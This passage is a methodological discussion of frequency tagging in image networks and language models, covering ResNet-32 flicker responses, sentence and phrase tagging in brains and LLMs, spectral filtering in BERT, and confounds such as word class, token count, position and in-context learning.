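| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 50 |

The experimenter can make the ratio arbitrarily large by adding repetitions. This gives stronger evidence that the animals and tools among these 100 names have different averages, but the experimenter could have calculated those averages exactly after one pass. To test whether animals and tools differ in general, the experimenter has to count each name as one observation, however often it appears, and shuffle the labels by name, so that all repetitions of a name get the same one.

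### Flickering images in ResNet-32

The problem of missing noise occurs in an experiment by Böge, Gunindi and colleagues (2024), reported in *Adapting the Biological SSVEP Response to Artificial Neural Networks*. They applied frequency tagging to ResNet-32, a feedforward image network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, to measure how important individual units are, for example to decide which could be removed to save computation. They reasoned that a network that resembles a brain should respond at the rate at which its input flickers.

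They made the left half of each picture flicker at 6 Hz and the right half at 7.5 Hz by multiplying the pixel values by a sine wave that ranged from 0.5 to 1. Each picture became a two-second sequence of 240 frames, at 120 frames per second. They gave the network these frames in order for 100 randomly chosen test pictures. For each frame, they averaged the positive responses of each filter, a group of units that respond to the same pattern in different parts of a picture. A Fourier transform then turned the 240 averages for each filter and picture into a spectrum with steps of 0.5 Hz.

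The spectra contained peaks at 6 Hz, 7.5 Hz and their harmonics. They also contained peaks at intermodulation frequencies, which are sums and differences of whole multiples of the two rates, such as 13.5 Hz (6 + 7.5) and 1.5 Hz (7.5 − 6). Values at all other frequencies were close to zero. Böge and colleagues divided the amplitude at each frequency by the average amplitude of the two nearest frequencies on each side. They counted a filter as important if this ratio exceeded 150 in at least 50 of the 100 pictures. Fewer filters met this criterion in the deeper layers, which they took as a sign that the units there contribute more evenly.

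The timing of the frames explains the high ratios. At 120 frames per second, a 6 Hz flicker repeats every 20 frames and a 7.5 Hz flicker every 16, so the whole picture repeats every 80 frames. The 240 frames are three identical cycles, and each produces the same activations in the network. A signal that repeats every 80 frames can contain only multiples of 120/80 = 1.5 Hz. The peaks that Böge and colleagues list are exactly the 20 multiples of 1.5 Hz up to 30 Hz. The neighbours of each peak are 0.5 and 1 Hz away, where a perfectly precise calculation would give zero. The ratio therefore compares the response with rounding error, so even a filter with a very weak response could exceed 150. The decline in deeper layers might come from accumulated rounding errors, or from filters that are inactive for many pictures.

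Nor do the new frequencies show that the network behaves like a brain, because a simple formula is enough to produce them. If a signal is the sum of two waves, cos a + cos b, squaring it gives

(cos a + cos b)² = 1 + ½cos 2a + ½cos 2b + cos(a + b) + cos(a − b)

With waves at 6 and 7.5 Hz, the result contains 12, 15, 13.5 and 1.5 Hz. *Measuring Distortion-Product Otoacoustic Emission With a Single Loudspeaker in the Ear* derives the general case. When a nonlinear system responds instantly, its output is a sum of powers of its input, and input frequencies f₁ and f₂ produce components at mf₁ + nf₂ for integers m and n. Weighted sums can change the amplitude and phase of existing frequencies but can't create new ones, as *Nonlinear Origin of SSVEP Spectra* explains for the linear parts of a brain model.

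ResNet-32 applies the function max(0, x) after most of its weighted sums, and the bend at zero creates harmonics. *Steady state evoked potential (SSEP) responses in the primary and secondary somatosensory* uses the same function to model harmonics and intermodulation in cats' brains. An untrained network also has this bend, so the peaks alone aren't evidence of learning. Böge and colleagues report no comparison with an untrained network, and they didn't test whether removing the "important" filters lowers accuracy.

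Intermodulation does show that some nonlinear step has combined the two flickering halves. In this experiment, however, that step may lie outside the network. The average over positive responses is a total divided by a count, and both can change as either half flickers. An average of this kind can contain intermodulation even if no unit receives input from both halves. There is also a more direct test for a combination. The experimenter gives the network four versions of the picture (both halves, only the left, only the right, and neither) and calculates

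f(both) − f(left) − f(right) + f(neither)

where f is the activation of one unit. If the unit only adds up separate contributions from the two halves, the result is zero. Four frames are enough for this test, compared with 240 for the flicker.

The experiment tagged parts of a picture rather than categories. Each sequence contained a single picture, with no base or deviant items, so the results can't show whether any filter distinguishes cats from planes. Searches of a preprint archive, PubMed and the wider web found no study that presents an artificial network with a deviant category at regular intervals.

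### What changes when the network has memory

The nearest case is Vinken, Boix and Kreiman (2020), in *Incorporating intrinsic suppression in deep neural networks captures dynamics of adaptation*. They started with AlexNet, whose activations are a fixed function of the current image, and gave each unit a form of fatigue. In the notation of *Mechanisms of human dynamic object recognition revealed by sequential deep neural networks*, which uses the same rule, the activation at step t is

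aₜ = max(0, inputₜ − βsₜ)

sₜ = αsₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)aₜ₋₁

where inputₜ is the usual weighted sum plus a constant. The fatigue s builds up while the unit is active and fades while it is silent. Vinken and colleagues used α = 0.96 and β = 0.7. With these values, a unit with a constant input of 1 starts with an activation of 1 and gradually falls to 1/1.7, or about 0.59.

This rule can create a response at the deviant frequency from rarity alone. Suppose one unit has an input of 1 for every base item and 0 for every deviant, and another unit has the reverse. Without fatigue, their total activation is always 1, so it has no response at the deviant frequency. With fatigue and a deviant in every fifth place, the first unit has little time to recover and settles at about 0.64, while the second reaches about 0.89. The total is then 0.25 higher for deviants, and its average coefficient over the harmonics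 is about 0.05.

Vinken and colleagues tested their network with two textures in random order, one appearing in 90% of presentations and the other in 10%. The network responded more strongly to the rare texture, as neurons in rat visual cortex had, and the difference grew from layer to layer. In the higher layers, the rare texture also produced a stronger response than it did in a control sequence of ten equally rare images. This second effect arose because the other images in the control sequence had reduced the responses of some of the same units. Researchers usually attribute the effect to surprise, but the network had no mechanism for forming expectations. The experiment used single textures instead of categories and did not include frequency analysis.

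Similar images tended to weaken this network's responses to one another. Making every item equally rare, as Lochy and colleagues did with letter strings, might therefore not remove the effect of rarity in a network with fatigue. If the network has similar activations for different tools, a stream of new tool names would still fatigue the units that respond to tools, and the response to the animals would depend partly on how rare the animal category is.

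Recurrent connections, through which a layer's earlier activations affect its later ones, can also make the order matter. *A neural network trained to predict future video frames mimics critical properties* (2018) describes a recurrent network trained on five pairs of images. After training, unexpected transitions between images produced a larger average response in the last layer of prediction-error units. Averaging the activations recorded during the sequence, separately for each place in the cycle, would capture this effect, while averaging those for each image shown by itself would miss it. The coefficients F₀ to F_{p−1} contain exactly the same information as the p averages from the sequence.

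With memory, the harmonics can differ because a response can continue into the following items. Varetti, Goldt and Piasini (2026), in *Noisy models of the ventral stream reveal the impact of recurrence*, include such persistence in some versions of CORnet, a recurrent image network. In a simplified form, each activation is the current input plus a fraction of the previous activation. If that fraction is one half, a difference of 0.5 at each deviant is followed by differences of 0.25, 0.125 and so on. For p = 5, the coefficients at the first two harmonics have lengths of 0.103 and 0.070 instead of 0.1 and 0.1.

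However, recurrence doesn't add noise. Varetti and colleagues call the original CORnet "entirely deterministic", since the sequence of images fully determines its output. To study random fluctuations, they added normally distributed noise to every layer, which lowered the network's accuracy at recognising images from 55.4% to 54.2%. With such noise, repetition couldn't reduce the denominator of the signal-to-noise ratio to rounding error. But the ratio would depend on how much noise the experimenter added, and it would still rise with longer sequences. Adding noise also wouldn't make the order informative in a feedforward network. If the noise enters before a nonlinear step, it may change the average activations, but the expected coefficient is still their difference divided by p.

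The experimenter can separate the effects of category and rarity in a network with memory by running the sequence twice, first with animals as deviants and then with tools. Swapping the roles reverses the sign of the category effect but not of the rarity effect. Suppose the deviants' average activation is 0.5 above that of the base items in the first run and 0.1 below it in the second. If the two effects add up, the category accounts for (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3 and rarity for (0.5 − 0.1)/2 = 0.2. An analysis of amplitudes alone would lose the minus sign, so it couldn't distinguish this result from 0.2 for the category and 0.3 for rarity.

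## What does frequency tagging measure in a language model?

In a language model, frequency tagging measures how a unit's average activation differs between positions in a repeating cycle. A category distinction can cause such a difference, but so can word class, the number of tokens in a word, the position in the text, the preceding words, or a pattern the model has learned from the sequence itself. The evidence comes from tagging sentences and phrases, an approach that began in brain research, rather than from tagging categories such as animals and tools.

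### Tagging sentences in the brain

Ding and colleagues (2016) used frequency tagging to test whether the brain groups words into phrases and sentences. They played people synthesised speech at about four one-syllable words per second, such as "dry fur rubs skin fat rat sensed fear". Every two words formed a phrase and every four formed a sentence, so phrases occurred at 2 Hz and sentences at 1 Hz. Nothing in the sound marked the boundaries, so only listeners who knew the language could tell where a sentence ended.

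Recordings of the brain's magnetic fields had peaks at 1, 2 and 4 Hz. English speakers who heard Chinese sentences also had the 4 Hz peak, but the two lower peaks appeared only when people heard their own language. With Chinese listeners, the peaks changed with the structure of the material:

| Chinese material | Peaks |
|---|---|
| Two-syllable noun, then two-syllable verb or verb phrase | 1, 2 and 4 Hz |
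| Two-syllable verbs and verb phrases only | 2 and 4 Hz |
| One-syllable verb, then three-syllable noun or noun phrase | 1 and 4 Hz |
| Shuffled syllables | 4 Hz |

Ding and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain builds a hierarchy of phrases and sentences. *Lexical representation explains cortical entrainment during speech comprehension* (Frank and Yang, 2017) showed that the peaks could have a simpler cause. Frank and Yang represented each word by a vector from a small network trained to predict neighbouring words in a large collection of text. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, so the vectors for nouns tend to resemble each other. A word's vector is the same in every sentence, and the model never combines the vectors into phrases.

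Frank and Yang put the vectors in the order of the original sentences, added random noise and calculated a frequency spectrum for each of the roughly 300 dimensions. The average spectrum for English had peaks at 1, 2 and 4 Hz. The Chinese results also closely resembled the brain recordings. The main exception was a very small 1 Hz peak for the shuffled syllables, which had kept their original places within the sentence.

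The peaks arise because word classes recur at fixed places. Nearly all the English sentences have the order adjective, noun, verb, noun. If m₀ to m₃ are a unit's average activations at the four places, its Fourier coefficients are

F(1 Hz) = [(m₀ − m₂) − i(m₁ − m₃)]/4

F(2 Hz) = (m₀ − m₁ + m₂ − m₃)/4

Here are three imaginary units that respond only to word class:

| Unit's activation | Adjective, noun, verb, noun | Size at 1 Hz | Size at 2 Hz |
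|---|---|---|---|
| High for nouns | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| High for verbs | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Highest for adjectives, lowest for verbs | 2, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first unit seems to follow phrases, the second both phrases and sentences, and the third only sentences, although none of them combines words. Frank and Yang got the same three peaks when they replaced each word's vector with one that identified only the word's most common class.

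To separate the two explanations, Frank and Yang proposed a "word salad" test that keeps the adjectives and verbs in place but replaces every noun with a random word from another class. The words no longer form sentences, but an adjective and a verb still appear every four words. The word-vector model therefore predicts a 1 Hz peak, while an explanation that depends on sentences predicts none. If the peak remained, word class would be enough to produce it. The brain could still follow the structure of real sentences as well, and they don't rule this out.

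Kalenkovich, Shestakova and Kazanina (2022), in *Frequency tagging of syntactic structure or lexical properties; a registered MEG study*, used Russian grammar to separate the explanations in another way. "Povar Diny pechot bliny" ("Dina's cook is making pancakes") consists of two two-word phrases. Replacing "Diny" with "Dine" changes the meaning to "The cook is making pancakes for Dina", and the sentence then divides into one word and a three-word phrase. If the brain tracks phrases, the peak at the two-word rate should be stronger for the first sentence type.

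In a simulation with word vectors, both types produced a two-word peak, and the peak was no larger for the first type. The brain recordings also showed no difference between the types. This fits the word-vector explanation, although a small effect of phrase structure could have gone undetected.

Other studies suggest further causes. *Neural tracking of phrases in spoken language comprehension is automatic and task-dependent* reports that brain activity tracked the phrase rate more closely for sentences than for lists of words. In one frontal area, however, tracking was also closer when people were asked to combine words, whether or not the words had any linguistic structure. Attending to pairs of words can therefore strengthen a response at the rate of the pairs. *Overt and implicit prosody contribute to neurophysiological responses previously attributed to grammatical processing* reports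 that the rhythm and melody of speech also contribute to these responses, including rhythm and melody that listeners supply in their minds.

### Six language models and an invented clock

An, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)*, applied sentence tagging to six language models: GPT-2, Gemma, Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and GLM-4. They examined units in the part of each layer that processes every token separately, after another part, called attention, has brought in information from other tokens. Their procedure had five steps:

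1. They joined four-word English sentences, or four-syllable Chinese ones, into a continuous text and ran it through the model.
2. They recorded one activation per unit for each English word or Chinese syllable. If a word or syllable consisted of several tokens, they averaged the activations over those tokens.
3. A language model has no natural presentation rate, so they treated the activations as if they came at 4 per second. This puts phrases at 2 Hz and sentences at 1 Hz, as in the brain experiment.
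4. They shuffled the activations 1,000 times. A unit passed if the real part of its Fourier coefficient at 1 or 2 Hz lay outside the range that contained 95% of the shuffled results.
5. They repeated the recording with the words of each sentence in random order. They converted the amplitudes in both conditions to z-scores, subtracted the random condition from the original one, and selected the units whose difference was at least two standard deviations above the mean.

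They called the units selected at 1 Hz "sentence neurons" and those selected at 2 Hz "phrase neurons". The fifth step was meant to narrow the results of the fourth, because the units that passed the shuffling test were spread almost evenly across all layers.

With the Chinese sentences, the selected units were most common in the later layers of the Llama models and GLM-4, the middle layers of GPT-2 and the early layers of Gemma. The newer version of each model had a smaller share in its highest-scoring layer: 4.5% for Llama 3.1, compared with 11% for Llama 2, and 22% for Gemma 2, compared with 27% for the first Gemma. An and colleagues suggest that the newer models may have reassigned units from grammar to more advanced abilities.

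Layers with many sentence neurons also had many phrase neurons, with correlations between 0.754 and 0.994. In 26 Chinese speakers with electrodes implanted in their brains, the researchers found no significant correlation between the two across brain regions. They conclude that the models process sentences and phrases together, while the brain processes them in different regions. But the conclusion about the models doesn't follow, because a unit that responds to verbs produces both the sentence and phrase frequencies. Layers with more units that respond to word class will therefore have higher counts of both kinds of neuron.

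### Word class or sentence structure?

An and colleagues added the random word order because of Frank and Yang's objection, but this control can't resolve it, because shuffling the words within each sentence both destroys the sentence structure and stops word classes from recurring at fixed places. A unit that responds only to verbs has a peak at 1 Hz in the original text and none in the shuffled text, just like a unit that represents whole sentences. The three hypothetical units in the table could all pass the test and be classified as a phrase neuron, a unit of both types and a sentence neuron, respectively.

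This problem occurs in practice in Frank and Yang's word vectors. Ten percent of their dimensions had a clear peak at the sentence or phrase rate but none at the word rate. Among these dimensions, those with larger peaks at 1 Hz tended to have smaller peaks at 2 Hz. Vectors with no information about sentences can therefore appear to have dimensions specialised for sentences and phrases.

The word salad test would be easy to run on a language model. Another option is to put every sentence in the same ungrammatical order, such as adjective, verb, noun, noun, which turns "dry fur rubs skin" into "dry rubs fur skin". The pattern of word classes still repeats every four words. For a unit that responds only to word class, the new order moves power between frequencies without changing the total. The unit that responds to nouns has a coefficient of 0.5 at 2 Hz in the original order, with a squared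 size of 0.25. In the new order, it has coefficients of 0.35 at 1 Hz and at 3 Hz, the mirror image of 1 Hz, and their squared sizes also add up to 0.25. If the total falls sharply in a real unit, its response depends on more than the classes of the individual words.

The most direct baseline is the spectrum of the model's token embeddings. Calculating it would repeat Frank and Yang's analysis with the vectors that the language model itself uses. Any peak in this spectrum can arise without sentence processing.

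A peak that grows in later layers may still reflect word class. "Fear" can be a noun or a verb, and its embedding is the same for both. A later layer can use the preceding words to distinguish the two uses, so its activations for nouns and verbs may differ more clearly even if no unit represents the sentence as a whole. Comparing the model with an untrained copy wouldn't separate the two explanations either, since training can teach a model both word classes and sentence structure.

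### How many units does the rule select?

An and colleagues say that all six models contain units dedicated to sentences and phrases. But their selection rule will find such units in almost any model, because its threshold is relative to the other units. In a normal distribution, 2.3% of values are at least two standard deviations above the mean, whatever the mean is. In any distribution, the share is at most 20%.

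The shuffling test provides little protection against false positives, since about 5% of units pass it by chance. If the activations were normally distributed noise with no rhythm, the two steps together would still select about 2% of the units at 2 Hz. This assumes that the mean and standard deviation in the last step come from all the units, as the definition indicates.

The rule also undermines the comparison between older and newer models. If it selects 2.3% of units at each of the two frequencies, at most 4.6% of the model's units are sentence or phrase neurons. They would make up at most 4.6% of each layer if they were spread evenly, but could reach about 18% in some layers if they were concentrated in a quarter of them. The fall from 11% in Llama 2 to 4.5% in Llama 3.1 could therefore mean that the units are spread more evenly, not that there are fewer of them. To compare models, researchers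 would need a threshold that doesn't depend on the other units in the same model, such as a fixed response size.

The shuffling test has another weakness at 1 Hz, because it uses only the real part of the coefficient. If the text starts with the first word of a sentence, this real part is

(m₀ − m₂)/4

so the test compares the first word with the third and ignores the second and fourth. A unit that is active only on the last word of each sentence has a coefficient of i/4, with a real part of zero. It would fail the test except by chance, although a unit that marks the end of a sentence is exactly what one would hope to find. Using the full amplitude would avoid this.

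Selection also affects the comparison between models and brains. An and colleagues calculated how similar the responses were in each of the 15 pairs formed by six experimental conditions. They did this for every model layer and every electrode channel, correlated each layer's similarities with each channel's, and averaged the correlations over the 100 best channels for each layer. For the sentence material, these averages were between 0.51 and 0.65 in the left hemisphere and between 0.40 and 0.45 in the right.

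With 15 independent pairs, correlations between unrelated sets would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.27. The best 100 of 1,000 unrelated channels would therefore average about 0.47. Without repeating the selection on shuffled data, we can't tell how much of the reported similarity is real.

### What a 2 Hz signal means with one value per word

The analysis uses only one activation per word, so at 4 words per second the highest frequency it can show is 2 Hz, because a wave needs at least two values per cycle, one high and one low. The coefficient at 2 Hz is the average activation for the odd-numbered words minus the average for the even-numbered ones, divided by two.

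A 2 Hz signal therefore means that a unit's activation alternates from word to word. This could happen because the words form two-word phrases or because every second word is a noun. A response to one word per sentence also contributes, since 2 Hz is the second harmonic of 1 Hz, so the unit that responds to verbs has equal coefficients at both frequencies. To find out whether a unit follows phrases, experimenters could move the phrase boundary, as in the Chinese sentences with a one-syllable verb and a three-syllable noun.

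The same problem arises with the more natural texts that An and colleagues tested. In sentences of eight words or syllables, they found peaks at 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 Hz, and in sentences of nine, at about 0.44, 0.89, 1.33 and 1.78 Hz. They attribute the peaks to different linguistic units. In the nine-syllable sentences, for example, they attribute the 0.89 Hz peak to half-sentences spoken in one breath and the 1.33 Hz peak to three-character phrases.

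With four activations per second, an eight-word sentence repeats at 4/8 = 0.5 Hz and a nine-word sentence at 4/9 ≈ 0.44 Hz. The reported peaks are the first four multiples of these rates, which are the only multiples up to the 2 Hz limit. Anything that happens once per sentence, such as a strong response to the first word, can produce all four peaks.

The published sentences also begin with capital letters in English and end with punctuation in both languages. If the models received the capitals and punctuation, a unit that responds to the start of a sentence in print would have the same peaks. An and colleagues report weaker peaks with sentences from Wikipedia, which they attribute to less regular content. The four-word English sentences don't have this problem because they have no capitals or punctuation.

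### Filtering activations by frequency

Frequency analysis can also be useful when nothing in the text repeats at a fixed rate. *Language Through a Prism* (Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman, 2020) used it to separate information that changes quickly, between one word and the next, from information that changes slowly over a text. The part of speech changes with almost every word, while the topic may stay the same for pages.

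They ran texts of up to 512 tokens through BERT, which reads the words on both sides of each token. For each unit, they wrote the series of activations x₀, x₁, … as a sum of cosine waves. The weight of wave k in a text of N tokens is

f(k) = Σ xₙ cos[π(n + ½)k/N]

They then set the weights outside a chosen band to zero and added the remaining waves back together. This produced a new activation for every token, and they trained probes on these activations for three tasks.

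The wave with index k completes a cycle every 2N/k tokens. Tamkin and colleagues calculate the periods differently and get values four times shorter. Their highest band supposedly has periods of 1 to 2 tokens, but no wave can complete a cycle in fewer than two tokens when there is one value per token. The table shows both versions:

| Band | Wave index k | Published period (tokens) | Period from the formula (tokens) | Task with the best result in this band |
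|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 130–511 | 1–2 | 2–8 | Part of speech |
| Mid-high | 34–129 | 2–8 | 8–30 | None |
| Mid | 9–33 | 8–32 | 31–114 | Type of utterance in a dialogue, such as an apology |
| Mid-low | 2–8 | 32–256 | 128–512 | None |
| Low | 0–1 | Over 256 | Over 1,000 | Topic of the document |

The high band was still less accurate than the unfiltered activations for part of speech. The middle band was about as accurate as they were for type of utterance, and the low band was much more accurate for topic.

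The low band in the last result keeps only a unit's average over the text and one very slow wave, so a probe given the filtered activation for "the" can also use information from every other word in the document. The improvement shows that averaging over a document helps to identify its topic. Averaging the token embeddings might help too, but Tamkin and colleagues don't report that comparison.

In a second experiment, they divided the units in BERT's last layer into five groups, restricted each group to one band and trained the model further. They then trained probes on individual groups (accuracy in percent):

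| Task | Low-band units | High-band units | All units | All units, BERT without filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 45.1 | 5.3 | 51.0 | 32.2 |
| Part of speech | 16.8 | 84.1 | 94.4 | 95.9 |

With 20 topics, guessing would be right about 5% of the time, so the high-band units were nearly useless for identifying the topic. The low-band units still gave some information about part of speech, so the separation was incomplete.

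In filtering, frequency describes how quickly something changes along a text, whereas a peak at the deviant frequency in frequency tagging comes from a rhythm that the experimenter built into the sequence. Filtering changes only the activations on which the experimenter trains probes, so the probes still need labels and the usual baselines.

### When names have several tokens

An experimenter could apply frequency tagging to the running example by giving a language model a long list of tool names with an animal name in every fifth place. In a feedforward network, the peak at the deviant frequency would equal one-fifth of the mean difference between the categories. In a token-by-token model, several things besides the category difference could cause the peak.

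One problem is that a name can consist of several tokens. Suppose every tool name has one token and every animal name has two. A cycle of four tools and one animal then has six tokens. In a token-by-token analysis, a unit that is active only on the second token of a word has a peak at one sixth of a cycle per token, whatever the words mean.

Averaging over the tokens of each word, as An and colleagues do, restores the five-item cycle but doesn't remove the effect of token count. If animal names have two tokens and tool names have one, a unit whose activation is 1 on the second token of a word and 0 otherwise has an average of 0.5 for animals and 0 for tools. Using only the last token gives 1 and 0. It is therefore better to use only single-token names or to match token counts across categories. Commas between names also add tokens, so the experimenter should use the same separator throughout.

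Averaging doesn't help when one token covers more than one of the items that the experimenter wants to separate. If a token contains two Chinese syllables, both get the same activation. Four syllables in two such tokens have activations a, a, b and b, so their 2 Hz coefficient is (a − a + b − b)/4 = 0. A model with longer Chinese tokens could therefore appear to process phrases less, even though the difference comes from how its tokenizer divides text.

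### Signals from position and earlier words

Language models also use the position of each token. GPT-2 adds a different vector to the token's embedding at each position, while the Llama models include position when computing attention between tokens. A unit's activation can therefore change along a list even if all the names are equivalent.

An and colleagues encountered one such effect, a strong response at the beginning in both the models and the listeners, so they used only the last 32 of every 36 syllables for their comparison with the brain. Even a single strong response can be misleading. For example, a unit might have an activation of 50 for the first token of any text and 0 for everything else. If a list of 500 names starts with an animal, one of the 100 animal names has an activation of 50, so the animals average 0.5 and the tools average 0. This difference is as large as the real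 category difference in the earlier 500-name example.

A single spike adds the same amount to every frequency, here 50/500 = 0.1, so it doesn't create a peak at the deviant frequency. But it can hide a real peak, because the neighbouring frequencies also have coefficients of 0.1. The experimenter can avoid this by discarding the first few items.

If the model had a response to position that repeated every five names, it would produce a peak for any list with a five-item cycle. The experimenter can test for this by running the list five times, with zero, one, two, three and four extra names in front. The extra names shift the response to animals but not the response to position. Lining up the five runs by the animals and averaging them removes the position signal, because the animals have occupied every place in the position cycle equally often.

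Activations also carry information from earlier words. Tamkin and colleagues trained a probe that identified a document's topic from the unfiltered activations of single tokens with 32.2% accuracy, far above chance. Many tokens, such as "the", carry almost no information about the topic on their own, so some of this information probably came from the surrounding text. The study used BERT, which reads in both directions, but a token-by-token model can also carry information forward.

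In the list of names, the activation for "rake" may therefore still contain a trace of the preceding name, "otter". Four tools in a row may also change the model's response to the next animal. The peak at the deviant frequency combines these effects with the difference between the names themselves.

To separate the effect of the names themselves from the effect of context, the experimenter can run each name in a separate text, store the activations, and arrange them in the original order. No name can affect another in this series, so its peak reflects only the names. Subtracting the peak's complex coefficient from the one for the continuous list gives the context's contribution.

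The same comparison would be useful for sentences. If the peaks at 1 and 2 Hz are just as large when the model reads each word separately, the model doesn't need to combine words to produce them. The experimenter could also start a new text for every sentence, so that words from one sentence can't affect the next. But then the strong response at the beginning of a text would recur once per sentence and look like the response of a sentence neuron. Putting an introduction of varying length before each sentence would help.

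### When the model learns the rhythm

A language model often continues patterns in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. After enough cycles of four tools and an animal, the model might predict an animal in every fifth position, and some of its units might respond to the position instead of the animal's name. This is an inference from how language models work, and An and colleagues did not test it. Their random word order would remove such a response along with the sentence structure.

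In-context learning could produce a deviant response even for arbitrary groups of words. Suppose an experimenter randomly divides 16 unrelated words into eight base words and eight deviants, then repeats them many times with a deviant in every fifth place. The model can learn from the list which words occur there, so any resulting difference would come from the prompt rather than from a distinction learned in training. People showed a deviant response with this design in De Rosa and colleagues' experiment, though possibly for other reasons.

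The experimenter should include arbitrary groups as a control, with the same numbers of words and repetitions as the real categories. It also helps to use each word only once, so that the model can't learn which arbitrary group a word belongs to. With real categories, the model can still learn that every fifth word names an animal, but only if it can recognise new animal names as such. A response based on this rhythm is therefore indirect evidence that the model distinguishes the categories, though not necessarily in the layer under study, which might only receive the prediction from elsewhere in the model.

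Irregular spacing makes the rhythm harder to learn. The experimenter can vary the distance between animals at random, for instance from three to seven places, and estimate the animals' effect by regression. The model may still partly predict when the next animal will appear, because an animal becomes more likely as the run of tools gets longer.

Another method is to keep the regular rhythm but sometimes put a tool in the fifth place or an animal somewhere else. Suppose one unit has these average activations:

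| | Every fifth place | Other places |
|---|---|---|
| Animal names | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Tool names | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Animals and tools differ by 0.5 in both columns, and the fifth place differs from the others by 0.2 in both rows. In a perfectly regular list, with only animals in the fifth place and only tools elsewhere, the experimenter would measure a difference of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. More than a quarter of this apparent category difference would come from the place. The exceptions have to be rare, since the model might otherwise stop predicting an animal in the fifth place, so the experimenter would need many lists to estimate the two averages for the exceptions well.
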